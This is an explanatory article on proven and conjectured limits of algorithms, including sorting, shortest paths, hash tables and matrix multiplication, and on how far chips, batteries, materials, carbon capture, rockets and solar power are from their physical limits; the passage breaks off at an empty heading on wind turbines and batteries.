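An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem, such as putting a list in order. For some problems, mathematicians have proved that every algorithm of a given kind must take at least a certain number of steps, called a lower bound. The best method of sorting by comparison comes within 1% of its lower bound. For many other problems, researchers had only conjectured limits, and several of those conjectures have been disproved since 2025. AI systems have also proved other limits, including one for multiplying matrices that most experts did not expect.

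### How running times grow

The time an algorithm takes depends on the computer, so theorists count steps and study how the count grows with the size of the input, n. An algorithm takes O(n²) steps if the count is at most some constant times n² when n is large. The constant can be any size, so 3n² and 300n² steps are both O(n²).

Growth rates matter because inputs can be very large. At a billion steps per second, an algorithm that takes n log₂ n steps handles a million items in 0.02 seconds. One that takes n² steps needs 17 minutes, and one that takes n³ steps needs 32 years.

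One fast algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easy. Proving a lower bound is usually much harder because the proof has to rule out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of.

### The sorting bound

Sorting has a lower bound with a short proof. Suppose an algorithm can learn about the items only by comparing two at a time. Three items can be in six different orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and the algorithm needs a third. In general, n items have n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, and k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k of them. The algorithm therefore needs at least

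log₂(n!) ≈ n log₂ n − 1.44n

comparisons in the worst case. The same minimum holds for the average over all starting orders. For a million items, it is 18.49 million.

Merge sort, one of the oldest computer algorithms, comes close to the proven lower bound on the number of comparisons needed to sort a list. It splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their first remaining items and taking the smaller one. Merge insertion, which Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959, comes closer by carefully choosing the order in which it inserts items into a sorted list.

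| Method | Comparisons for a million items | Above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Proved minimum | 18.49 million | – |
| Merge insertion, worst case | 18.60 million | 0.6% |
| Merge sort, worst case | 18.95 million | 2.5% |
| Quicksort, average | 24.8 million | 34% |

It may be impossible to eliminate all of the remaining 0.6%. For 12 items, the formula gives a minimum of 29 comparisons, but a computer search in the 1960s showed that every method needs at least 30 in the worst case.

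The sorting bound is a limit on a design, because it covers only algorithms that compare items. Radix sort can sort whole numbers without comparing them. It treats a 32-bit number as four digits, each with 256 possible values. It puts the numbers into 256 bins according to the last digit, collects them in bin order, and repeats this for each digit to the left. After four passes the list is sorted. Sorting a million numbers this way takes 4 million placements, while a comparison sort needs at least 18.49 million comparisons. Each placement can use eight bits of information about a number, while a comparison gives only one. But radix sort needs items that break up into a few digits, whereas comparison works for anything that has an order.

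### Two theorems about shortest paths

Navigation software has to find the shortest route from one place to others. The standard algorithm, which Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, keeps a provisional distance for every place it has reached. It repeatedly picks the place with the smallest provisional distance, makes that distance final, and checks whether the roads from there give shorter routes to the neighbours. It stores the places whose distances are still provisional in a heap, a data structure that quickly returns the smallest item. On a map with n places and m roads, a good heap gives a running time of O(m + n log n).

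Dijkstra's algorithm finishes places in order of their distance from the start, so it also sorts them. If the only roads are direct ones from the start to each place, listing the places by distance is the same as sorting the road lengths, and the sorting bound applies. But if the places lie along a single one-way road, the road already gives their order and no comparisons are needed.

Haeupler, Hladík and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Optimality of Dijkstra via Beyond-Worst-Case Heaps*, proved that Dijkstra's algorithm can adapt to such differences. With the right heap, it can list the places on any map in order of distance, and the time it takes with the least favourable road lengths is within a constant factor of the best possible for that map. The lower bound again comes from counting possible orders, but only those the road layout allows.

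Ordinary heaps are too slow for this. Suppose 1,000 places each have a direct road from the start, and another road leads through a chain of a million places, all closer to the start than the 1,000. An ordinary heap holds the 1,000 the whole time, so removing each place in the chain takes about log₂ 1,000, or 10, steps. The total is about 10 million steps, when about a million would do. Haeupler and colleagues designed a heap in which the number of steps needed to remove an item depends on how many items were added after it. Each place in the chain is removed before anything else is added, so removing it takes only about one step.

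Duan, Mao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* that no similar sorting barrier applies to finding the distances alone, though researchers had generally believed one did. Their algorithm takes O(m log^(2/3) n) steps, fewer than Dijkstra's when the map has few roads per place.

Dijkstra's algorithm is slow when many places are waiting at once, because it has to keep finding the closest one. The new algorithm first shrinks this waiting group. It runs k rounds of a simpler method that extends every path by one road per round and does no sorting. This finishes every place whose shortest path from the group uses at most k roads. The shortest path to any unfinished place runs through a member of the group that leads to at least k places. At most one place in k can be such a member, so the algorithm has far fewer to deal with. It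 then divides the problem into ranges of distance and repeats the process within each, without ever sorting all the places.

Haeupler's theorem and Duan's algorithm are consistent because they concern different tasks. Sorting places by distance takes about n log n comparisons even when the distances are known, but this work is unnecessary if only the distances matter. For a million places, log₂ n is about 20 and its two-thirds power is 7.4, so Duan's algorithm could be at most 2.7 times faster than Dijkstra's on a sparse map if the constant factors were equal. Its steps are more complicated, which could easily cancel that gain.

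For two-way roads, *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) reduces the factor log^(2/3) n to slightly more than the square root of log n. An earlier algorithm for this case spent most of its time preparing the map with a separate local search from each place, and the new one replaces these with a single search. All these algorithms only add and compare road lengths. As with sorting, whole numbers are easier, and an algorithm known since 1999 handles two-way roads with whole-number lengths in time proportional to the size of the map.

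### Yao's conjecture on hash tables

A hash table stores items in numbered slots and uses a formula to choose each item's slot. If that slot is full, the program tries another. When a fraction δ of the slots is empty, finding an empty one by trying slots at random takes about 1/δ attempts, or 1,000 in a table that is 99.9% full.

In 1985 the computer scientist Andrew Yao conjectured that no greedy method could do substantially better for the hardest item to place. A greedy method puts each item in the first free slot it tries and never moves it. Martín Farach-Colton, Andrew Krapivin and William Kuszmaul disproved the conjecture in *Optimal Bounds for Open Addressing Without Reordering* (2025). Krapivin had found the main idea as an undergraduate, without knowing about the conjecture.

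Their greedy method divides the table into levels, each smaller than the one before. An item tries a few slots in the first level and moves to the next if they are full. There are about log(1/δ) levels with about log(1/δ) attempts in each, so the total number of attempts is proportional to (log 1/δ)². At 99.9% full, that is about 100 attempts instead of 1,000, leaving out constant factors. They also proved that the number of attempts can't grow more slowly than this for any greedy method, so a proved limit has replaced the conjectured one.

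Yao had also proved that the average search in a greedy table must take longer as the table fills up. A second method avoids that limit by sometimes skipping a free slot and leaving it for a later item. Its average search time stays below a fixed number no matter how full the table is.

### 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths

The algorithm that refuted the 3SUM conjecture, about finding three numbers that add up to zero, also refuted the conjecture that finding the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

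Both problems can be turned into multiplying two long, thin matrices, which are tables of numbers. One matrix has N rows and D columns, and the other has D rows and N columns, with D much smaller than N. Their product has N² entries, but only about N²/√D of them are needed. Calculating those one at a time takes N²√D steps, because each needs D multiplications. Fast matrix multiplication can produce the whole table in about N² steps, but most of those entries are not needed. The new algorithm takes N²/D^0.063 steps, which is less time than it would take to write out the whole table.

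The algorithm starts from a formula that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981 for calculating two small matrix products together. Applying the formula repeatedly breaks the large product into a branching tree of small multiplications, and the algorithm skips the branches that don't contribute to any wanted entry. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this idea with better-known formulas and failed. The idea works with Schönhage's formula because many entries share the same branches.

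The saving for 3SUM grows very slowly with the length of the list. For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the saving is less than 2%. Halving the number of steps would take a list of about 10^376 numbers. A randomised version with an exponent of 1.998 would save 4% at a billion. These figures leave out the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as "enormous". In the simplest version of their theorem, the smallest case has D = 4 and matrices with at least 4^18 (69 billion) rows.

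The result still improved the theoretical running time for many other problems through reductions, which are ways of solving one problem with an algorithm for another. These problems include choosing items to fit a limited capacity, comparing the structures of RNA molecules, and finding the second-shortest route through a network.

Other reductions run only in the opposite direction. For example, a fast way to check whether any three of n points lie on a line would solve 3SUM quickly, but a fast method for 3SUM does not solve the geometry problem. Researchers have lost their main reason for thinking the geometry problem is hard, but they have not gained a faster way to solve it.

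There had been signs that 3SUM might be easier than it looked. About n log² n comparisons between sums of the numbers are enough to determine the answer, although nobody knew how to choose those comparisons quickly. Researchers also knew how to write a proof of either answer, yes or no, that a computer could check in about n^1.5 steps. They know of nothing similar for satisfiability, the problem of finding values for n yes-or-no variables that make a logical formula true. The conjecture that no algorithm for satisfiability is much faster than trying all 2^n combinations is therefore better supported, and the new method does not affect it.

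### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be matrices, so the saving repeats at every scale. Each time n doubles, the work grows by a factor of 7 instead of 8, so the exponent falls from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

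Researchers then spent decades lowering the exponent:

| Year | Exponent | Saving over n³ at n = 10,000, without constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.807 | 6 times |
| 1981 | 2.522 | 82 times |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 315 times |
| 2026 (Zadeh) | 2.3712 | 328 times |
| 2026 (OpenAI) | 2.25 | 1,000 times |

Progress after 1990 was very slow. In *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, Zadeh (2026) adjusted 212,820 numerical settings within the usual approach and lowered the exponent by less than 0.00002. In the same month, OpenAI lowered it to 9/4 by a different route that started from multiplying polynomials. OpenAI's original proof covered complex numbers. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) explain a version that holds in every number system with the usual four operations.

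Many experts expected the exponent to keep falling towards 2. It cannot go below 2, because any algorithm has to write down all n² entries of the product. Until November 2026, nobody had proved a higher minimum. The best results showed only that an algorithm needs a constant multiple of n² multiplications, such as 2.5n². In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident the exponent was 2, although they had no strong argument for it.

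On 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the proof, which assumes that a better algorithm exists and derives a contradiction. Such an algorithm could repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the items in a list are different, but a separate argument shows that these networks cannot shrink below a certain size. OpenAI wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside rebuild of the roughly 258,000 lines of code, which two independent checking programs accepted.

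The best exponent now equals its theoretical limit, but this does not settle how fast a computer could multiply matrices of ordinary size. OpenAI's paper also gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications for each n. For n = 1,000 that is 2.8 million, only slightly more than the older bound of about 2.5 million. Strassen's method, applied at every scale, needs about 280 million, so the true minimum lies somewhere in that hundredfold range.

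OpenAI announced another pair of matching bounds on the same day. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal of N samples into its frequencies, had taken about N log N steps since the 1960s. According to Aaronson, the minimum is close to N times the square root of log N if each step may only add and scale numbers. For a million samples, this would mean up to 4.5 times fewer steps, again ignoring constant factors.

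### A limit on quantum computers

AI has also confirmed a limit that experts had guessed. Quantum computers can factor large numbers far faster than any known method for ordinary computers, because factoring contains a hidden repeating pattern that they can detect. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture implying that quantum computers have no comparable advantage on random data. In November, PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced a proof that the company's research system had found using an unreleased Anthropic model. PSI also wrote the whole proof in Lean.

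The conjecture, as stated in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), is about polynomials whose variables are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. It holds that any such polynomial with degree d and variance Var has a variable whose influence is at least a fixed power of Var/d, up to a constant factor. A variable's influence measures how much changing that bit alters the polynomial's value on average.

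This matters because the chance that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits. If the algorithm reads the input T times, the polynomial has degree at most 2T. An ordinary algorithm can read the most influential bit, put its value into the polynomial, and repeat. Each reading removes some uncertainty, and for most inputs the answer is almost certain after at most some power of T readings.

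The theorem therefore rules out exponential savings in readings for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs. Smaller savings are still possible, as are large ones on data with a pattern. The theorem also does not count the time an ordinary computer would need to work out which bit to read next. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, notes that most researchers had not expected such speed-ups, and that the result does not change how anyone builds quantum computers.

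### Constant factors and hardware

An algorithm with the best possible growth rate can still be useless in practice. OpenAI's first proof of the 9/4 exponent showed that fast algorithms exist without constructing one, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the proof gives no matrix size at which the method would be competitive. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) later supplied an explicit algorithm, but its growth rate alone does not determine the size at which it would become competitive. If its constant factor were a million times that of Strassen's method, it would be faster only for matrices with more than 58 billion rows, and each matrix would have over 10^21 entries. In the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen gives neglected constant factors as one reason to doubt that such bounds constrain AI much.

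Counting steps also treats every step as taking the same time. A processor can add two numbers in less than a nanosecond, but it may wait about 100 nanoseconds for a number from main memory. Quicksort averages 34% more comparisons than the minimum, yet many programming libraries use a version of it because it works through memory in order and needs little extra space. Python uses a variant of merge sort, partly because comparing two items is slow in that language. Merge insertion makes the fewest comparisons of the three but is rarely used, because its complicated bookkeeping takes longer than the comparisons it avoids.

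Even for sorting, engineers can still gain speed without reducing the number of comparisons. In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev, an AI system that searched for better sequences of processor instructions, found shorter routines for sorting lists of three to five items. By DeepMind's figures, they made sorting up to 70% faster for very short lists and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items.

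## Computing and other technologies still far from their limits

The best computer chips use several million times as much energy per operation as physics requires. That minimum follows from Landauer's limit, the least heat that erasing one bit of information can produce. Today's kind of transistor probably cannot get close to it, because it may improve by only about 200 times. Batteries, strong materials, non-chemical rockets and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air are also far from their limits.

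### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. He based this on a thought experiment in which a single particle stores each bit, according to *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023). The particle is in a box at temperature T, with a removable wall across the middle. The left half stands for 0 and the right half for 1. Erasing the bit means making sure the particle ends up on the left, wherever it started.

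One way to do this is to take out the wall and slowly push a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle. The particle bounces off the piston and resists it with an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant and V is the volume still open to the particle. Adding up the work as V falls by half gives

work = kT ln 2

The particle has the same average energy at the end as at the start, because the temperature has not changed, so all this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 K it comes to

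1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least that much entropy, so at temperature T they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat, whatever mechanism erases the bit. At room temperature, one joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Markov notes that experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

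Cooling the chip does not lower the minimum total energy needed for each erasure. At 3 K the minimum heat per erasure is a hundredth of that at 300 K, but a refrigerator needs at least 99 joules of work to move one joule from 3 K to 300 K, so even an ideal refrigerator uses all the energy saved.

### Operations per joule in 2026

Comparing this limit with real chips requires an estimate of how many bits a calculation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note, considers one operation on two 8-bit numbers. Sixteen bits go in and eight come out, so the operation erases at least eight. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. It estimates that chips in use perform about 10¹³, so efficiency could still rise by a factor of about 3 million.

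Chips released since then have not changed that much. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes an AI chip that performs over 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second on 750 watts. NVIDIA gives figures for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its new Rubin chips. Dividing speed by power gives these peak rates, with NVIDIA's older H100 for comparison:

| Chip | 16-bit operations per joule | 8-bit | 4-bit |
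|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.8 × 10¹² | – |
| Microsoft Maia 200 (2026) | 1.7 × 10¹² | 6.7 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 1.6 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹³ |

At 8 bits, the 2026 chips are therefore slightly below Forethought's round figure, and the gain factor is about 4.3 million, or 6.6 powers of ten. Maia's rates may be a little too high, since heise's *Microsoft Azure* estimates its power at 880 watts. Real programs also run well below peak rates because chips spend time and energy moving data. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) allows for this by assuming only 10¹² operations per joule, which would raise the gain factor to 30 million.

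Forethought's limit is generous, however, because it assumes that an 8-bit multiplication erases only ten bits. An ordinary circuit discards bits at each of its hundreds of gates, so erasing so few would require logic that preserves most intermediate results. If the circuit erased 1,000 bits per operation, the limit would be 100 times lower.

### The limit for present chip technology

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how energy-efficient CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all digital chips, could become. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, which is 207 times the H100's rate and about 180 times Rubin's. Their estimate is highly uncertain,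 with a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

At 8 bits, their estimate is about 25,000 times lower than Forethought's limit. Several obstacles account for the difference.

Transistors use more energy than Landauer's limit of kT ln 2 partly to avoid errors. A transistor holds its bit behind a barrier of energy E, and thermal noise can push the bit over it with a probability of roughly exp(−E/kT). A barrier of kT ln 2 would fail half the time. A chip like the H100 has 80 billion transistors, and if a tenth of them switch in each clock cycle, they switch about 10¹⁹ times a second. To make only one error a year, the chip would need a barrier of about 61 kT, which is 89 times Landauer's limit. Ordinary transistors turn all of that energy into heat when they switch.

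A multiplication also takes many switches. Ho and colleagues calculate that a bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in each operation. Circuits that control the multiplier could raise this to 3,000.

Wires waste still more energy. Sending a bit along a wire charges and discharges it, which uses energy equal to the wire's capacitance times the square of the voltage. In a modern chip, the average wire length per transistor is about 240 nanometres. Sending a bit that far at 0.7 volts uses 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, about 8,000 times Landauer's limit. The capacitance of wires per centimetre has hardly changed in 15 years. Longer connections use more energy. Fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules, enough for some 30 multiplications at 16 bits.

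Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut the energy in the wires by a factor of 49, but transistors would no longer work well as switches. At room temperature, the current through an ordinary transistor falls by at most a factor of ten for each 60 millivolts. The off current can therefore be very close to zero at 0.7 volts, but at 0.1 volts it is still about 2% of the on current, so billions of idle transistors leak. At the theoretical minimum voltage, 36 millivolts, the on and off currents differ only by a factor of four.

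The last obstacle is speed, because Landauer's limit can be reached only if the piston moves slowly enough for the particle to stay at the temperature of the box. A faster piston heats the particle, which then pushes back harder. Working logic gates typically give off about 100,000 times the minimum heat, according to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026). Slower chips would waste less energy, but it would take more of them to do the same work.

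In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), Epoch AI, the research group where Ho worked, measured the past rate of improvement. At 40% a year, chips would use up a possible 180-fold improvement in about 15 years. Recent progress at a fixed precision has been slower. Rubin performs only slightly more 16-bit operations per joule than the H100 did four years earlier, and much of the gain since the H100 has come from using fewer bits.

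### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer does not have to erase any to calculate. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, so the gate has lost information. Landauer realised that a larger gate could do the same job without this loss. One such gate, the Toffoli gate, has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third if they are both 1. With the third input set to 0, the third output is the AND of the other two inputs, and the three outputs together determine the inputs.

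A computer made of such gates soon fills up with intermediate results. Charles Bennett showed in the 1970s how to clear them without erasing anything. The computer calculates the answer, copies it to blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards until the rest of the memory is in its original state.

The electronics must also recover the energy stored in its wires instead of turning it into heat. A circuit can do this by raising and lowering the voltage gradually. If a wire has capacitance C and resistance R, charging it to a voltage V over a long time t wastes about

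CV² × RC/t

so taking twice as long halves the loss, and no fixed minimum remains. *Quantum technologies need a Quantum Energy Initiative* (2021) lists superconducting circuits and specially driven CMOS among the devices that have operated below Landauer's limit.

These are small demonstrations. A useful machine would need more gates, memory and time for each calculation than an ordinary one, and Markov doubts that the approach saves energy in practice. Reversible gates alone would not recover the 30 to 60% of energy that conventional chips lose in wires and the amplifiers along them, because those parts already preserve information. The physicist David Wolpert said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that statistical physicists consider the idea a non-starter.

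### A dispute about the reachable part

Writers on the forum LessWrong have argued about how much of the gap could be closed. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell estimated that the graphics chips of 2021 were only a factor of 10 to 100 from their practical limits. He reasoned that a reliable bit takes up to one electronvolt, or 56 times Landauer's limit. He also treated a wire as a row of elements about a nanometre long, each using that much energy to pass the bit on. This gives about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre of wire, close to what real chips use.

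A writer called DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that physics requires neither energy loss. A device can store a bit behind a high energy barrier and recover most of the energy when it erases the bit, and moving a bit requires no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which recover none of this energy. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who offered the prize in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, found an objection based on reversible computing unconvincing.

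In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, the physicist Steven Byrnes disputed the idea that a wire copies a bit from one nanometre to the next. When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises, it rises along the whole wire almost at once. Byrnes estimated that a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a signal clearly above the noise. Chips use around 500 millivolts because their transistors operate at that voltage. Since energy grows with the square of the voltage, chips use hundreds of thousands of times more energy than the wire requires. A different kind of switch, or a tiny voltage converter at each transistor, could let the wires run at a lower voltage. Byrnes called such a reduction "very hard but not impossible" and did not expect it soon.

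Byrnes's account of wires is more convincing, because it uses standard circuit theory and explains the energy real chips use. But Cannell's practical estimate is fairly close to the factor of 200 that Ho and colleagues found. It is still disputed whether anyone can mass-produce a low-voltage switch or a reversible processor, and thermodynamics does not settle that question.

### Software

Forethought also estimated that AI software could improve until a system needed about a trillion times less computation to learn the same things (12 powers of ten, with a range from 9 to 15).

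Forethought's estimate starts with the human brain, which performs roughly 10²⁴ operations by its reckoning while a person grows up and learns. Forethought assumes that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹. If operations in the two are equally useful, the software is 5 powers of ten less efficient than the brain. Forethought then adds another 4 to 10 powers of ten because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution probably did not find the best way to learn.

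This figure is much less certain than the one for chips, because no law of physics or theorem supports it. The training size of GPT-6 was a guess based on the growth between earlier models. Sharma gives estimates of the brain's speed that range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, that is between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and the higher figure would reduce the first step from 5 powers of ten to 3. The other 4 to 10 powers of ten are a judgement about learning methods that nobody has invented yet.

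Software has been improving quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates that put the gain at roughly threefold to fourfold a year. At threefold a year, a trillionfold gain would take 25 years, but the past rate is weak evidence of where the limit lies.

### Batteries, materials, carbon capture and rockets

Outside computing, the obstacle varies from one technology to the next:

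| Technology | Present value | Limit | Possible improvement | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery energy | 280 watt-hours per kg (good car cell) | 2,570 (lithium and sulphur) | 9 times | Knowledge |
| Strength of materials | 8 gigapascals (best carbon fibre) | 130 (perfect graphene) | 16 times | Manufacture |
| Carbon dioxide from air | 2,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne | 120 | 17 times | Cost |
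| Rocket exhaust speed | 4.6 km per second | 5.2 (hydrogen and oxygen) | 1.1 times | The fuel's energy |

The chemical reaction in a battery limits how much energy it can store per kilogram. When two lithium atoms combine with a sulphur atom, they send two electrons through the circuit at about 2.2 volts, which works out to 2,570 watt-hours per kilogram of lithium and sulphur. Lithium and oxygen would give about 3,460, and lithium and fluorine 6,300, which is among the highest figures for any two elements. Today's car batteries store less because they use heavier materials that hold lithium in a stable framework, and because about half of a cell's mass is casing, metal foil and other parts that store no energy. In 2023 a Chinese team reported a laboratory cell with 711 watt-hours per kilogram, but cells like this wear out quickly. In lithium–sulphur cells, the sulphur compounds dissolve and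 drift to the wrong electrode, while lithium metal grows needles that can short-circuit the cell. The main obstacle is that chemists don't yet know which materials would prevent both problems for thousands of charges.

Metallurgists have long known why materials are weaker than their theoretical limits. In a perfect crystal, a whole plane of atoms would have to slide over the next one at once. The stress this takes can be estimated as the material's shear stiffness divided by 2π, or about 13 gigapascals for iron. Real crystals of pure iron begin to slide at roughly 0.03 gigapascals because they contain dislocations, places where a row of atoms is out of line, which can move through the crystal one row at a time. In brittle materials such as glass, small cracks concentrate the stress instead. Tiny samples can be almost free of flaws, and in 2008 researchers at Columbia University measured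 a strength of 130 gigapascals in a microscopic sheet of graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms. A larger piece is more likely to contain a flaw and breaks at the worst one, so reaching such strengths in bulk would require making flawless material by the tonne.

Capturing carbon dioxide takes energy because air contains so little of it, about 427 molecules in every million. If R is the gas constant and x is that fraction, the minimum work for each mole is

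RT ln(1/x) = 19 kilojoules

at 25 °C, or about 120 kilowatt-hours per tonne. Plants that absorb the gas in a solid filter and then heat the filter use about 2,000, roughly three-quarters of it as heat at 100 °C. Heat that cool could deliver at most 20% of its energy as work. Counted as work, the plants therefore use about 800 kilowatt-hours, which is 6.7 times the minimum and not 17. Even a perfect process would have to handle at least 1.3 million cubic metres of air for each tonne. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour the minimum energy would cost $12, while present plants cost several hundred dollars or more per tonne, much of it for fans, filters and buildings. Engineers know how to capture the gas, but not how to do it cheaply.

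Chemical rockets are already close to their limit. Burning hydrogen in oxygen releases 13.4 megajoules per kilogram of steam, and if all of that became motion, the exhaust would leave at 5.2 kilometres per second. The best engines reach 4.6 kilometres per second. Rockets that get their energy from nuclear reactions can exceed this limit. In American ground tests in the 1960s, reactors heated hydrogen enough to give an exhaust speed of about 8 kilometres per second in a vacuum. A rocket leaving Earth orbit for Mars must gain about 4 kilometres per second. With such an engine, 61% of its starting mass would remain after the burn, compared with 42% for the best chemical engines. Cost and safety have kept these nuclear engines out of space. An engine that used the fragments of split uranium atoms as its exhaust could expel them at nearly 13,000 kilometres per second, but nobody knows how to build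 a practical one.

Ion engines, which accelerate charged atoms with electricity, already produce exhaust speeds of 30 to 40 kilometres per second on spacecraft. They cannot replace chemical rockets at launch because they would need too much power, which equals half the thrust times the exhaust speed. Lifting a 1,000-tonne rocket off the ground with an exhaust speed of 40 kilometres per second would take about 200 gigawatts, the output of some 200 large nuclear reactors.

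## Near the limit on one measure, far from it on others

A theoretical limit applies to one measure of performance, and a design close to that limit may still have plenty of room to improve on other measures. Between 1980 and 2012, solar modules became 1.9 times as efficient, while their cost per watt fell by a factor of 27. Efficient devices can also add up to an inefficient system, and the world's energy system is only about 11% efficient. Compression programs have long used almost as few bits as their predictions allow, but better predictions have since cut the size of compressed text by two-thirds.

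### The cost of solar power

Physics limits how much electricity a solar module can produce from a given amount of sunlight, but not what the module costs. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, collected figures for typical silicon modules, with prices in 2015 dollars:

| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module cost per watt | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
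| Module efficiency | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Price of silicon per kilogram | $126 | $36 | $26 |
| Thickness of the silicon (micrometres) | 500 | 300 | 180 |
| Share of production free of faults | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| Yearly output of a typical factory (megawatts) | 1 | 13 | 1,000 |

If only the efficiency had changed, a watt would still have cost about $15 in 2012.

It is hard to divide the fall among its causes because their effects multiply. Higher efficiency spreads the cost of a module over more watts, for example, which saves more money when silicon is expensive. Kavlak and colleagues dealt with this by using an average of the costs at the start and end of each period. For 1980 to 2001 that average is $12.3 per watt, so the rise in efficiency from 8% to 13% saved

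$12.3 × ln(13/8) = $6.0 per watt

or 24% of the total fall. The other causes work out as follows:

| Cause | Share of the fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per wafer area | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
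| Fewer faulty products | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% |

The share of the fall attributed to larger factories depends heavily on the model. Kavlak and colleagues assumed that a tenfold increase in a factory's output nearly halves its labour, energy and equipment costs per module, and attributed 8% of the fall before 2001 to larger factories. An earlier study, which applied economies of scale to all costs, attributed 46%. In both studies, efficiency explained some of the fall but not most of it.

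Higher efficiency can still lower the price of solar modules, but not by much. Raising a module's efficiency from 24% to silicon's limit of 29.4% would cut its cost per watt by 18%, if the module cost no more to make.

Electricity from new large solar plants cost $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, 89% less than in 2010, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report by Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). A complete plant now costs 67 cents per watt, less than the module alone cost in 2012. IRENA attributes about 60% of the fall in plant costs to modules and the inverters that convert their current for the grid, and another 30% to the rest of the equipment, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in ‘firm LCOE’*.

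The price of solar electricity did not fall in 2025, because more expensive financing and slightly lower output cancelled the savings on equipment. It ranges from $35 per megawatt-hour in India to $65 in Germany. Dardour and colleagues blame high costs in Germany and the United States partly on slow permits and grid connections, which a better solar cell would not speed up.

### Wind turbines and batteries

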